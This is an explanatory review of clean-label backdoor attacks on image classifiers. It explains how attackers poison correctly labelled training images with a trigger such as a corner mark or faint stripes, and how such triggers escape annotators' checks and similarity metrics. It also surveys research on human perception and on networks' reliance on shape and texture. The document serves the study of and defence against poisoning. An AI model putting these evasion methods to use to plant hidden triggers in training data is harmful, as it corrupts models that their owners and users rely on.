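# Human perception and clean-label backdoors: how image models learn patterns that annotators overlook

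## Clean-label backdoors and the argument from human perception

A clean-label backdoor is a hidden response that an image classifier learns from training pictures whose labels are all correct. Someone alters a few of those pictures so that they share a pattern, and the trained classifier gives a particular answer whenever the pattern appears. On all other pictures, it works as its owner expects. The usual explanation is that people who check a dataset look at what each picture shows, while a neural network can use anything in the pixels that correlates with the label, including details that people miss or ignore.

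### How a classifier learns from labelled images

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody writes down rules for recognising an airplane. Training sets the parameters instead, from a large collection of images to which people have attached class names. It looks for the parameters θ* that make the network's total error on those images as small as possible:

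$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(F_\theta(x_i),\, z_i)$$

Here x_i is one training image, z_i is its label, and F_θ(x_i) is the network's output for that image. The loss L is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each of which should reduce the sum. The formula uses only pixels and labels, so it doesn't include the reasons a person would give for calling the picture an airplane.

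Much of the research on backdoors uses CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has the other 10,000.

Suppose someone takes a few hundred of the 5,000 airplane photographs and puts a small black-and-white square, three pixels by three, in the bottom-right corner of each. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used a mark of this kind in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*. The pictures still show airplanes, and their labels still read "airplane". But a network trained on the whole set may learn to associate the mark with the airplane class so strongly that it classifies a photograph of a frog with the same mark as an airplane. It still classifies a frog without the mark as a frog. The learned response to the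 mark is the backdoor, the mark is its trigger, and airplane is the target class.

### From wrong labels to correct ones

The first backdoors of this family relied on wrong labels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training digits, added a single bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels to the bottom-right corner, and labelled each copy as a different digit. That corner was always dark in the original images, so the bright pixels appeared only where they had been added. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. With the single pixel, the retrained network's error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and it failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of the marked digits. In a second experiment, on road signs, their network classified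 more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs.

Models simpler than deep networks also learn such a response. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated the digit experiment on three much simpler classifiers, with a white square in the corner of 5% to 20% of the training images. The classifiers assigned between 97% and 100% of the marked test images to the target class. Their accuracy on ordinary digits changed by little more than one percentage point.

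These are cases of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who inspects these images can see that the labels are wrong, for example when a frog is labelled "airplane". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label remains the one a careful person would choose.

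Clean-label attacks typically need more altered images than attacks that also change the labels, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat because the people who supply data often don't label it. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or another outside process assigns the label.

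Later work has limited the attacker in other ways too. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker trained the network for the victim and could change any training setting. Work on clean-label poisoning usually gives the attacker access only to data. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a victim who gathers images from several outside sources. The attacker can alter a limited number of those images but cannot change the network's design or how the victim trains it. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the attacker further, to a supplier who provides the pictures for a single class, such as a plant species that grows only in the supplier's region, and who knows nothing about the other classes or the model.

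Papers differ in what they assume the attacker can do. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can inspect the current model but can't change labels or interfere with the annotators. The argument from perception requires only a weaker attacker, who controls some training images but neither the labels nor the training procedure. After training, the attacker also needs a picture with the trigger to reach the network, because the backdoor does nothing until then. NIST lists this control over test images as a separate capability. Where a camera supplies the pictures, the trigger can be a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses.

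### How researchers measure a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the trained network's accuracy on unaltered test images. The attack success rate is the share of test images from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. The rate excludes images of the target class because the network should assign them to that class even without a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 airplanes among its 10,000 test images, so the attack success rate for an airplane backdoor is measured on the other 9,000. If the network classifies 8,100 of them as airplanes when they carry the trigger, the rate is 90%. Even a network with no backdoor mistakes a few birds and ships for airplanes, so its rate is low but seldom zero.

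An owner who tests the network on ordinary images measures only clean accuracy, so the test will not detect a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

Papers measure the size of the intervention in different ways. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks (2025)* defines the poisoning rate as the share of the whole training set that the attacker altered. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation (2026)* divides by the number of images in the target class instead, which gives the class poisoning rate. Both papers call their figure the poisoning rate or poison rate, although for CIFAR-10 the class rate is ten times the rate for the whole training set. When Turner and colleagues write of 6% poisoning, they mean 6% of one class, which is 300 of 5,000 airplane images, or 0.6% of the 50,000 training images.

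| Experiment | Images altered | Class poisoning rate | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10% | 1% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Yang and colleagues, IN-100 | 520 | about 40% | 0.4% |

IN-100 is a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection with a hundred classes. The poisoning rate of 0.4% in the last row amounts to two fifths of the target class if the classes are of roughly equal size. A clean-label attacker can poison only the target class, so the rate for the whole dataset cannot exceed 10% with ten equal classes or 1% with a hundred. The trigger can therefore be common in the target class even when the overall rate is low. In the CIFAR-10 result of Yang and colleagues, the rate is low by either measure. They altered 20 images and reached an attack success rate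 of up to 95.72%.

The changes in that experiment were also faint. Digital images store the brightness of red, green and blue as separate whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation bound is the largest change allowed to any of these values, and researchers write it as a fraction of 255. Yang and colleagues used a bound of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, so a mid-grey value of 128 could change to anything from 118 to 138.

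A bound of this kind limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. The corner mark covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, less than 1%, but at full contrast it can turn a white pixel black, which exceeds any small bound. A faint pattern spread over every pixel can stay within the bound. The bound does not determine which of the two a person would notice.

### Coarse shading and fine detail

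Many accounts of these triggers refer to spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. In one of the airplane photographs, brightness hardly changes along a row of pixels crossing open sky, so this variation is low-frequency. At the edge of a wing, brightness jumps within a pixel or two, and this sudden change contains high frequencies.

The two can be pulled apart. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing and direction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, arrange these waves by frequency around a centre point and draw a circle around it. The waves inside the circle, turned back into a picture, give the coarse part x_l, and those outside give the fine part x_h. Nothing goes missing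 in the split:

$$x = x_l + x_h$$

Wang and colleagues split eight CIFAR-10 test images into coarse and fine parts. They judge that, to a person, the coarse parts look almost identical to the originals and the fine parts are barely perceptible. In one of the images, an airplane, the coarse part is a soft-edged dark body on a pale background, and the fine part holds the outlines, small markings and grain. Both parts contribute to the same pixel values in the file, however, and the network receives their sum.

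High frequency and small size are different properties, though discussions of triggers sometimes confuse them. The corner mark changes only one spot in the picture, but its sharp edges contain a broad mix of frequencies, including low ones. A faint set of narrow stripes covers the whole photograph, yet nearly all its variation is at a single high frequency.

### The argument in four premises

Zhi and colleagues explicitly give the perceptual explanation, writing that clean-label backdoor attacks "exploit the mismatch between human and model perception". Annotators label a picture by its meaning, while the model may learn to associate the target class with a subtle pattern, which may be high-frequency or localised. The argument has four premises.

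1. A label check confirms only that the visible content of an image fits its label.
2. A network can use any pattern in the training images that predicts the label, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with what the label means.
3. Some patterns that people overlook or discount are easy for a network to separate from the rest of the image.
4. Training gives such a pattern enough weight to override the content of other images, even though the content of the altered training images already explains their label.

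A dataset can therefore carry a backdoor even if every label is correct. This conclusion concerns only what is possible, not how many altered images a backdoor takes or how often anyone has planted one outside a laboratory.

The strength of the first premise depends on the task annotators agree to do. *From ImageNet to Image Classification (2020)* reports that ImageNet annotators originally validated a single proposed label for each image. Similarly, the students who labelled CIFAR-10 each received a class name and a batch of pictures found under that name, and removed the ones that did not belong. A marked image of an airplane passes this kind of check even if the annotator clearly sees the mark. The third premise therefore has to cover patterns that people notice but discount as well as those they overlook, since either kind is enough for the argument. An annotator might dismiss a full-contrast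 square in the corner as a watermark or a scanning fault, and might not notice a faint pattern over the whole image.

Correct labels mainly weaken the fourth premise. In a dirty-label set, a marked frog is labelled "airplane", so recognising airplanes does not help the network fit that image, but the mark does. In a clean-label set, the marked photographs labelled "airplane" do show airplanes. The network can reduce the loss on them by recognising airplanes, as it does on the unmarked ones, and may give the mark very little weight. Turner and colleagues found this when they added the plain corner mark and changed nothing else. A weak association between the mark and the label would not be enough, because at test time the mark must outweigh a clearly visible frog. The first three premises could therefore all be true of a dataset, and a network trained on it could still classify a marked frog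 as a frog.

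## What people notice when they check an image and its label

Clean-label poisoning strictly requires only that a person who looks at an altered picture finds its label plausible, whatever they make of the pattern. Discussions often confuse this with two stronger claims, that the pattern is too faint for the person to see, or that the person sees it but dismisses it as noise, a watermark or a compression fault. A photograph of an airplane is still correctly labelled "airplane" when it has a visible mark on it. An annotator can also reject a frog labelled "airplane" even if the pattern is invisible.

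Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, call an attack label-consistent if every altered training image appears correctly labelled to a human. Under this definition, the trigger can be visible, and their first experiments used a fully visible corner mark. As a separate improvement, they made the mark fainter by shifting the pixels under it by 16, 32 or 64 brightness levels instead of turning them black or white. They note that an attacker may be able to train with the faint mark and use the full-contrast one later, when nobody is inspecting the images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* is stricter and requires that people be unable to perceive the trigger.

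The need for a plausible label also limits how far an attacker can change the photographed object, such as an airplane. Tsipras and colleagues distort the object as well as adding a mark, and with enough distortion the picture visibly stops matching its label. The clean-label condition does not limit how conspicuous a mark in the corner can be.

Tsipras and colleagues also tested what inspecting labels can catch. They hid 100 marked images, most of them mislabelled, in a training set of 50,000. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the 100 marked images, while a random batch of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. In a clean-label set, the marked images would already have correct labels, so an inspector might report the marks only if asked to look for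 them.

### Why faint fine detail is hard to see

Vision scientists measure what people can see by showing them light and dark stripes on a plain background and lowering the contrast until the stripes disappear. The lowest contrast a person can detect is the threshold. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so high sensitivity means faint stripes are visible. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* describes the graph of sensitivity against spatial frequency as roughly an upside-down U.

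The horizontal axis is in cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe, and a degree is about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, put peak sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, while *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function* gives a usual range of 2 to 6. Sensitivity falls for coarser and finer stripes. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, combined measurements from 18 studies into one model of the curve. They also describe an earlier model that derives the curve from the optics of the eye, noise in the light receptors and nerves, and inhibition between neighbouring cells. Sensitivity also depends on the brightness of the background, the size of the pattern, how far it is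 from where the person is looking, and the person's age.

The curve is plotted against frequency at the eye, which changes with viewing distance and zoom. Hammou and colleagues assume about 60 screen pixels per degree, a standard for watching full-HD television. At that density, a CIFAR-10 image shown at its original size is about half a degree wide. Its finest possible stripes, one pixel light and one pixel dark, have a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, far above the curve's peak. If an annotator enlarges the image tenfold, these stripes drop to 3 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is highest. A pattern that is high-frequency in the file may therefore be easy to see on the screen.

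Fine detail is hard to see only when it is faint. Hammou and colleagues cite an experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan, who asked people to adjust the contrast of stripes of different widths until it looked equal. At low contrast, very fine and very coarse stripes needed extra contrast to match medium ones. At high contrast, stripes of all widths needed nearly the same contrast to match.

These measurements use plain backgrounds, but most photographs are full of texture. Texture can hide an added pattern, an effect called masking. In the experiments that Hammou and colleagues draw on, people needed more contrast to detect a pattern once the background had visible contrast of its own. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, report a simple rule from their earlier experiments on patches of natural images:

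$$c_{\text{threshold}} \propto L \times C \times S$$

The contrast an added pattern needs to be detectable depends on the background's brightness, its contrast, and its similarity to the pattern. If the background's contrast doubles and the other two stay the same, the pattern needs twice the contrast. Fine stripes are therefore likely to be harder to spot across a frog on gravel than across the open sky behind an airplane. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* describes a related effect on patterns that people can already see, in which a texture appears to have less contrast when a similar texture surrounds it.

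A pattern that resembles its background can still be easy to see. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports that observers were most sensitive to the targets that most resembled their backgrounds. This was because of how the two aligned. Where light parts of the target fell on light parts of the background, they added up to a strong local contrast. Shifting the target slightly could make it either easy to see or undetectable. A fixed trigger added to several hundred photographs will align differently with the texture of each, so its visibility is likely to vary.

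### Tests of whether people can find a trigger

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, published in February 2026, includes a test of whether people can spot triggers. The researchers told 20 participants what triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five pictures and asked them to choose the one with the trigger. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. Someone guessing at random would miss the altered picture 80% of the time. The participants missed it 80.78% of the time on a subset of CIFAR-10, 80.43% on ten ImageNet classes and 79.45% on photographs of cars.

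If every participant judged all 200 groups, each figure rests on 4,000 answers, enough to detect an advantage of two or three percentage points over guessing. In networks trained on data with this trigger, the attack success rate was 98.27% on the CIFAR-10 subset, 72.44% on the ImageNet classes and 39.91% on the cars, at a class poisoning rate of 20%. This is good evidence that a trigger can be invisible in practice and still work. But an image generator produced the altered pictures, and according to the paper, generated pictures have flaws that make triggers harder to identify, so the result may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

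An earlier test in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a visible trigger with five that the paper classes as invisible. The paper's own trigger is an ordinary object that an image generator adds to the scene, here a harness on a dog. For each type of trigger, 40 participants judged 10 altered and 10 unaltered pictures, giving 800 answers. The participants had been told how the attacks work. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

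| Trigger | Errors on altered pictures | Errors on unaltered pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave-like stripes | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Second image blended over the first | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Reduced colour depth | 13.8% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Hidden data spread through the pixels | 33.75% | 34.75% | 34.3% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 42.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Added object (harness) | 58.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% |

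The briefed participants almost always spotted the faint stripes, even though the paper lists this trigger as invisible. They did no better than chance at spotting the added harness, although it is easy to see. The comparison isn't quite even, because the unaltered pictures in the harness test also showed dogs in harnesses. Participants had to tell an added harness from a real one, whereas for the other triggers they had to tell an altered picture from an ordinary one. Still, an annotator has no reason to be suspicious of a dog in a harness, so this trigger is a clear example of a pattern that people can see and still accept.

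The dirty-label attack in that paper labeled the altered dog pictures as a different breed, so someone who knew the breeds could have rejected them without noticing anything about the harness. The test therefore measured how well the trigger blends in, not whether the pictures would pass a label check.

Unlike ordinary annotators, the participants in both tests knew that some pictures contained triggers, and in the 2026 test they knew that exactly one in five did. An annotator working quickly through thousands of pictures, told only to confirm a class name, would probably notice less. A determined inspector could notice more by enlarging the pictures, boosting their contrast or looking at many pictures from one class together, where a mark in the same corner of each would stand out. Neither test measured how much these methods help. Comparing each picture with its original would help even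 more, but Wang and colleagues point out that inspectors of a poisoned dataset normally don't have the originals.

### Why similarity scores cannot replace people

Tests with people are slow, so many papers report a similarity score instead. The score compares the altered picture with the original, and the paper treats a high similarity as a sign that people would not notice the change. The oldest of the common scores is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

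$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by two levels gives an MSE of 4 and a PSNR of about 42 decibels. Changing only the nine pixels of a corner mark, by about 21 levels each, gives the same PSNR. The formula ignores the location and pattern of the changes, so a slight overall brightening and a set of fine stripes of equal strength get the same result.

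SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure within small regions of two pictures. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network trained to classify images and measures how much the network's internal responses to them differ.

Hammou and colleagues tested 34 such scores against measurements of human vision. In one test they added stripes of varying width and contrast to a plain background and checked whether each score followed the human threshold for seeing them. On their scale, where higher is better, PSNR reached 0.428, SSIM 0.062 and a common version of LPIPS 0.393. SSIM did badly because it gives too much weight to fine changes and too little to medium-width ones, which people see best. A trigger made of soft, medium-width stripes could therefore get a good SSIM score and still be obvious to an annotator.

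LPIPS did much better on masking, scoring 0.879 and 0.839 on two tests, while PSNR and SSIM barely reflected the effect. None of the 34 metrics reproduced the finding that bold stripes of different widths look equally strong. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), which presents a metric based on a model of human contrast sensitivity, notes that LPIPS became very popular in computer vision despite "underwhelming performance on image quality datasets". ColorVideoVDP scored highest on the plain-background test, at 0.89, but Hammou and colleagues used the same sensitivity model as their reference for human vision.

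Using LPIPS here is also circular, because the argument from perception depends on a difference between people and neural networks, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate what people see.

All 34 scores need the original picture for comparison, because they estimate how different two pictures would look to someone who could see both. An annotator sees one picture and a class name, so even a perfect score of this type would not measure what the annotator judges.

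### Whether people respond to the patterns that networks use

The word "mismatch" suggests that networks respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Psychologists have tested this with adversarial images, which are designed to make a trained network give a wrong answer. Some are photographs with small changes, and others are abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as an object.

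In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to an adversarial image. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. In the first, participants saw 48 abstract patterns, each with the network's label and one random alternative. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of them beat chance. When all 48 labels were shown at once, 88% of participants still beat chance. Another experiment used photographs with a small patch of altered pixels in the bottom-right corner. For all 22 photographs, participants preferred the network's wrong label to a random one. The patch sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object named in the network's label, such as a milk can.

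Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks use at least some of the same features to link an image to a label, but they don't suggest that people would spontaneously call these patterns bagels or milk cans. In their analogy, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be a dog, but a network has to choose a label either way. On this reading, people and networks can detect the same resemblance and differ mainly in what they do with it.

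Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those results and found much less agreement. In the experiment with 48 labels, the original method counted participants as beating chance if they matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, and it also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. By that measure, about 45% of participants would appear to agree with the network even if they were blindfolded. The average participant chose the network's label for only 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment agreed with the network on half of the images or more.

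Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, 200 participants chose among four labels for each of ten patterns. When the other three labels were random, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When those labels named objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network classified a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to make the choice difficult, but the network had chosen "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 labels that included all three. In another experiment, which used noise-like images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet, agreement was at chance overall and not reliably above it for any single image.

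These results support a stronger reading of "mismatch", in which people use a pattern's visible features to narrow down the possibilities, while the network assigns a single class from those features alone.

The two groups also disagree about the cause. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher images with tiny changes to every pixel, but they attribute this to the limits of the eye rather than to how people recognise objects. Some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel value on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or pose. They think networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore". Both explanations can be right for different triggers, since the limits of the eye matter for a faint pattern over the whole image but not for a full-contrast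 square in the corner.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether faint changes to images affect people. In their first experiment, 38 participants saw photographs very briefly and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had changed pixel values by up to 32 levels to push networks towards the wrong class. These changes raised participants' error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same changes flipped upside down.

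Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, used changes of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like a given class. In the most informative version, the researchers had pushed the two copies towards different incorrect classes. A participant might be asked which of two nearly identical omelettes looked more like a cat. The answers leaned the same way as the networks', by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. They also changed when the researchers asked about the other class, so participants were not just picking the more distorted picture.

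With changes of only two levels, participants chose the answer the manipulation favoured on 52% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. A network that the researchers had not used to design the changes did so on 85.3%. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore rule out the idea that people are completely insensitive to these patterns. Their results favour a difference of degree, since the effect on people was a small fraction of the effect on the network.

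None of these three studies used a backdoor trigger. Their images exploit what networks have already learned from ordinary pictures, so there may be a real resemblance for people to notice. A trigger such as a black-and-white square doesn't look like an airplane, and nobody could guess from the square alone that a poisoned network would classify the image as one. The most relevant result for checking labels comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who showed participants single altered images and asked directly for the class. Participants made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels.

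## Shape, texture and local detail in human and machine recognition

Zhi and colleagues describe the patterns behind clean-label backdoors as subtle and sometimes localised, which suggests that people recognise whole objects while networks rely on fragments. Researchers have tested this contrast by altering one kind of visual information in a picture and checking whether people and networks can still name the object. The networks were trained on unpoisoned images, so the results show how classifiers normally work, not how they respond to a trigger.

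### Shape, texture and colour

A cue is anything in an image that helps to identify what it shows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) sorts cues into shape, texture and colour. Shape is the information in contours and in the arrangement of parts. Global shape is the outline of the whole object, such as an airplane's body with its wings and tail, while local shape is the form of a part, such as an engine or a wheel. Texture is repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, such as fur or brickwork. Colour is the information lost when an image is converted to greyscale.

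An iPod and a comic book have the same global shape, a rectangle, but differ in local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and a practical test for texture: a texture stays recognisable when cut into small pieces of different sizes, as honeycomb does. The boundary between shape and texture depends on scale, since one bottle has a shape but a picture filled with bottles is closer to a texture.

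By these definitions, the black-and-white corner mark that Turner and colleagues used is a local shape, because it appears once in the picture. Faint stripes covering the whole picture are a texture. If networks favoured texture over shape, that would help explain why stripes work as a trigger, but not why the corner mark does.

### The evidence for a texture bias

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) pass the same small filters over every part of an image and combine the results in successive layers. Many researchers assumed that these layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a CNN that calculates the evidence for each class separately in every small patch of the image, then averages over the patches. Because it ignores where each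 patch was, it cannot assemble parts into whole objects. On images 224 pixels wide, BagNet's top five answers included the correct class 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel-wide patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel-wide patches. The lower figure is about the same as that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

Some of the patches that mattered most had little to do with the object. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. They labelled a picture of a miniskirt "book jacket" because some small lettering, which nobody had planted, outweighed the skirt. VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, also misclassified this picture.

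A BagNet averages the evidence from separate patches, and each patch contributes the same evidence whatever the rest of the picture contains. Five unconnected wheels would therefore count more strongly towards "bicycle" than a photograph of a real one. Similarly, a mark in the corner of a frog photograph would make the network answer "airplane" if it carried enough evidence for that class. Ordinary CNNs only partly resemble BagNets. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 barely combined information from places more than 30 pixels apart, but that deeper and more accurate networks combined more of it.

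BagNets show that local detail is enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, but they don't show that other networks depend on it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using "cue-conflict" images, in which shape and texture suggest different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface appearance of another. Ten people and four CNNs assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

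The researchers had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so unfamiliarity with such images could explain the result. The cue-conflict images looked more like photographs, so this explanation applied less to them.

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet have a strong texture bias. Their images became the standard test of which cues a network uses.

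### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues find three faults in the experiment. First, style transfer did not isolate texture, because it also carried over colour and pieces of local shape. In a boat repainted with a chair texture, for example, parts of chairs are still visible. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so a CNN that adds up evidence across the image received much more evidence for the texture class. Third, participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

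Kim and colleagues confirmed that the images are hard to read. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in images from the original set and from a new set of their own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, participants scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures in the original set. In the new set, they scored 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

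The usual shape-bias score also does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose among all their classes instead of a preselected few, they identified only 4% of the original shapes and 21% of the textures. On the new images, with a revised score, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference.

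### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A cue-conflict image, in which two cues point to different classes, shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it relies on either cue in an ordinary photograph, where both point to the same class. To measure that reliance, researchers remove or weaken one cue and see how much accuracy drops.

Preference is more relevant to a backdoor, because a frog with an airplane trigger is a cue conflict, in which the frog's body indicates one class and the mark another. A poisoned network may classify unmarked photographs entirely by object shape, yet still classify by the mark when it appears. Evidence that networks rely mainly on object shape would therefore not rule out the argument from perception.

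Burgert and colleagues measured how much 20 people and a range of networks relied on shape, texture and colour to recognise 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They weakened global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Participants saw each picture in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons.

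The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
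| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets information pass directly between any two of them, so its design does not favour neighbouring pixels as a CNN's does.

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. People also did worst without local shape, so they differ from the networks in degree. Neither people nor the networks needed the overall outline much, at least for these pictures.

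The result also holds beyond the 16 categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the basic ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. It relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, corn and stone walls.

The 28% figure probably overstates the weakness, because an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 scored 36% without local shape.

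Shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues laid the edges from a shuffled picture over the intact original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the loss of local shape accounts for much of the damage but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the same edges. The basic ResNet-50's sensitivity to the edges matters here because they left the object almost untouched.

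### The dispute over texture

A larger drop in accuracy might mean that a network relies more on one cue, or just that the researchers damaged that cue more. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, make this objection to the work of Burgert and colleagues. To compare the damage, they calculate J, the distance between the 16 categories divided by the spread within each, from a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. Their index of damage is the share of J that an alteration removes:

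$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

An index value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the pictures and shape by warping them. At matching index values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

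This does not settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how they weakened each cue. At the settings they used as typical examples, four of the five CNNs did worse with blurring than with warping even before any matching. Blurring also softens contours. Burgert and colleagues measured contour preservation on a scale where an unaltered picture scores 1. This kind of blur scored 0.58, and their own edge-preserving filter scored 0.86. Some of what Jiang and colleagues call reliance on texture may therefore be reliance on sharp local contours. Both studies show that CNNs lose accuracy when detail within the object is damaged.

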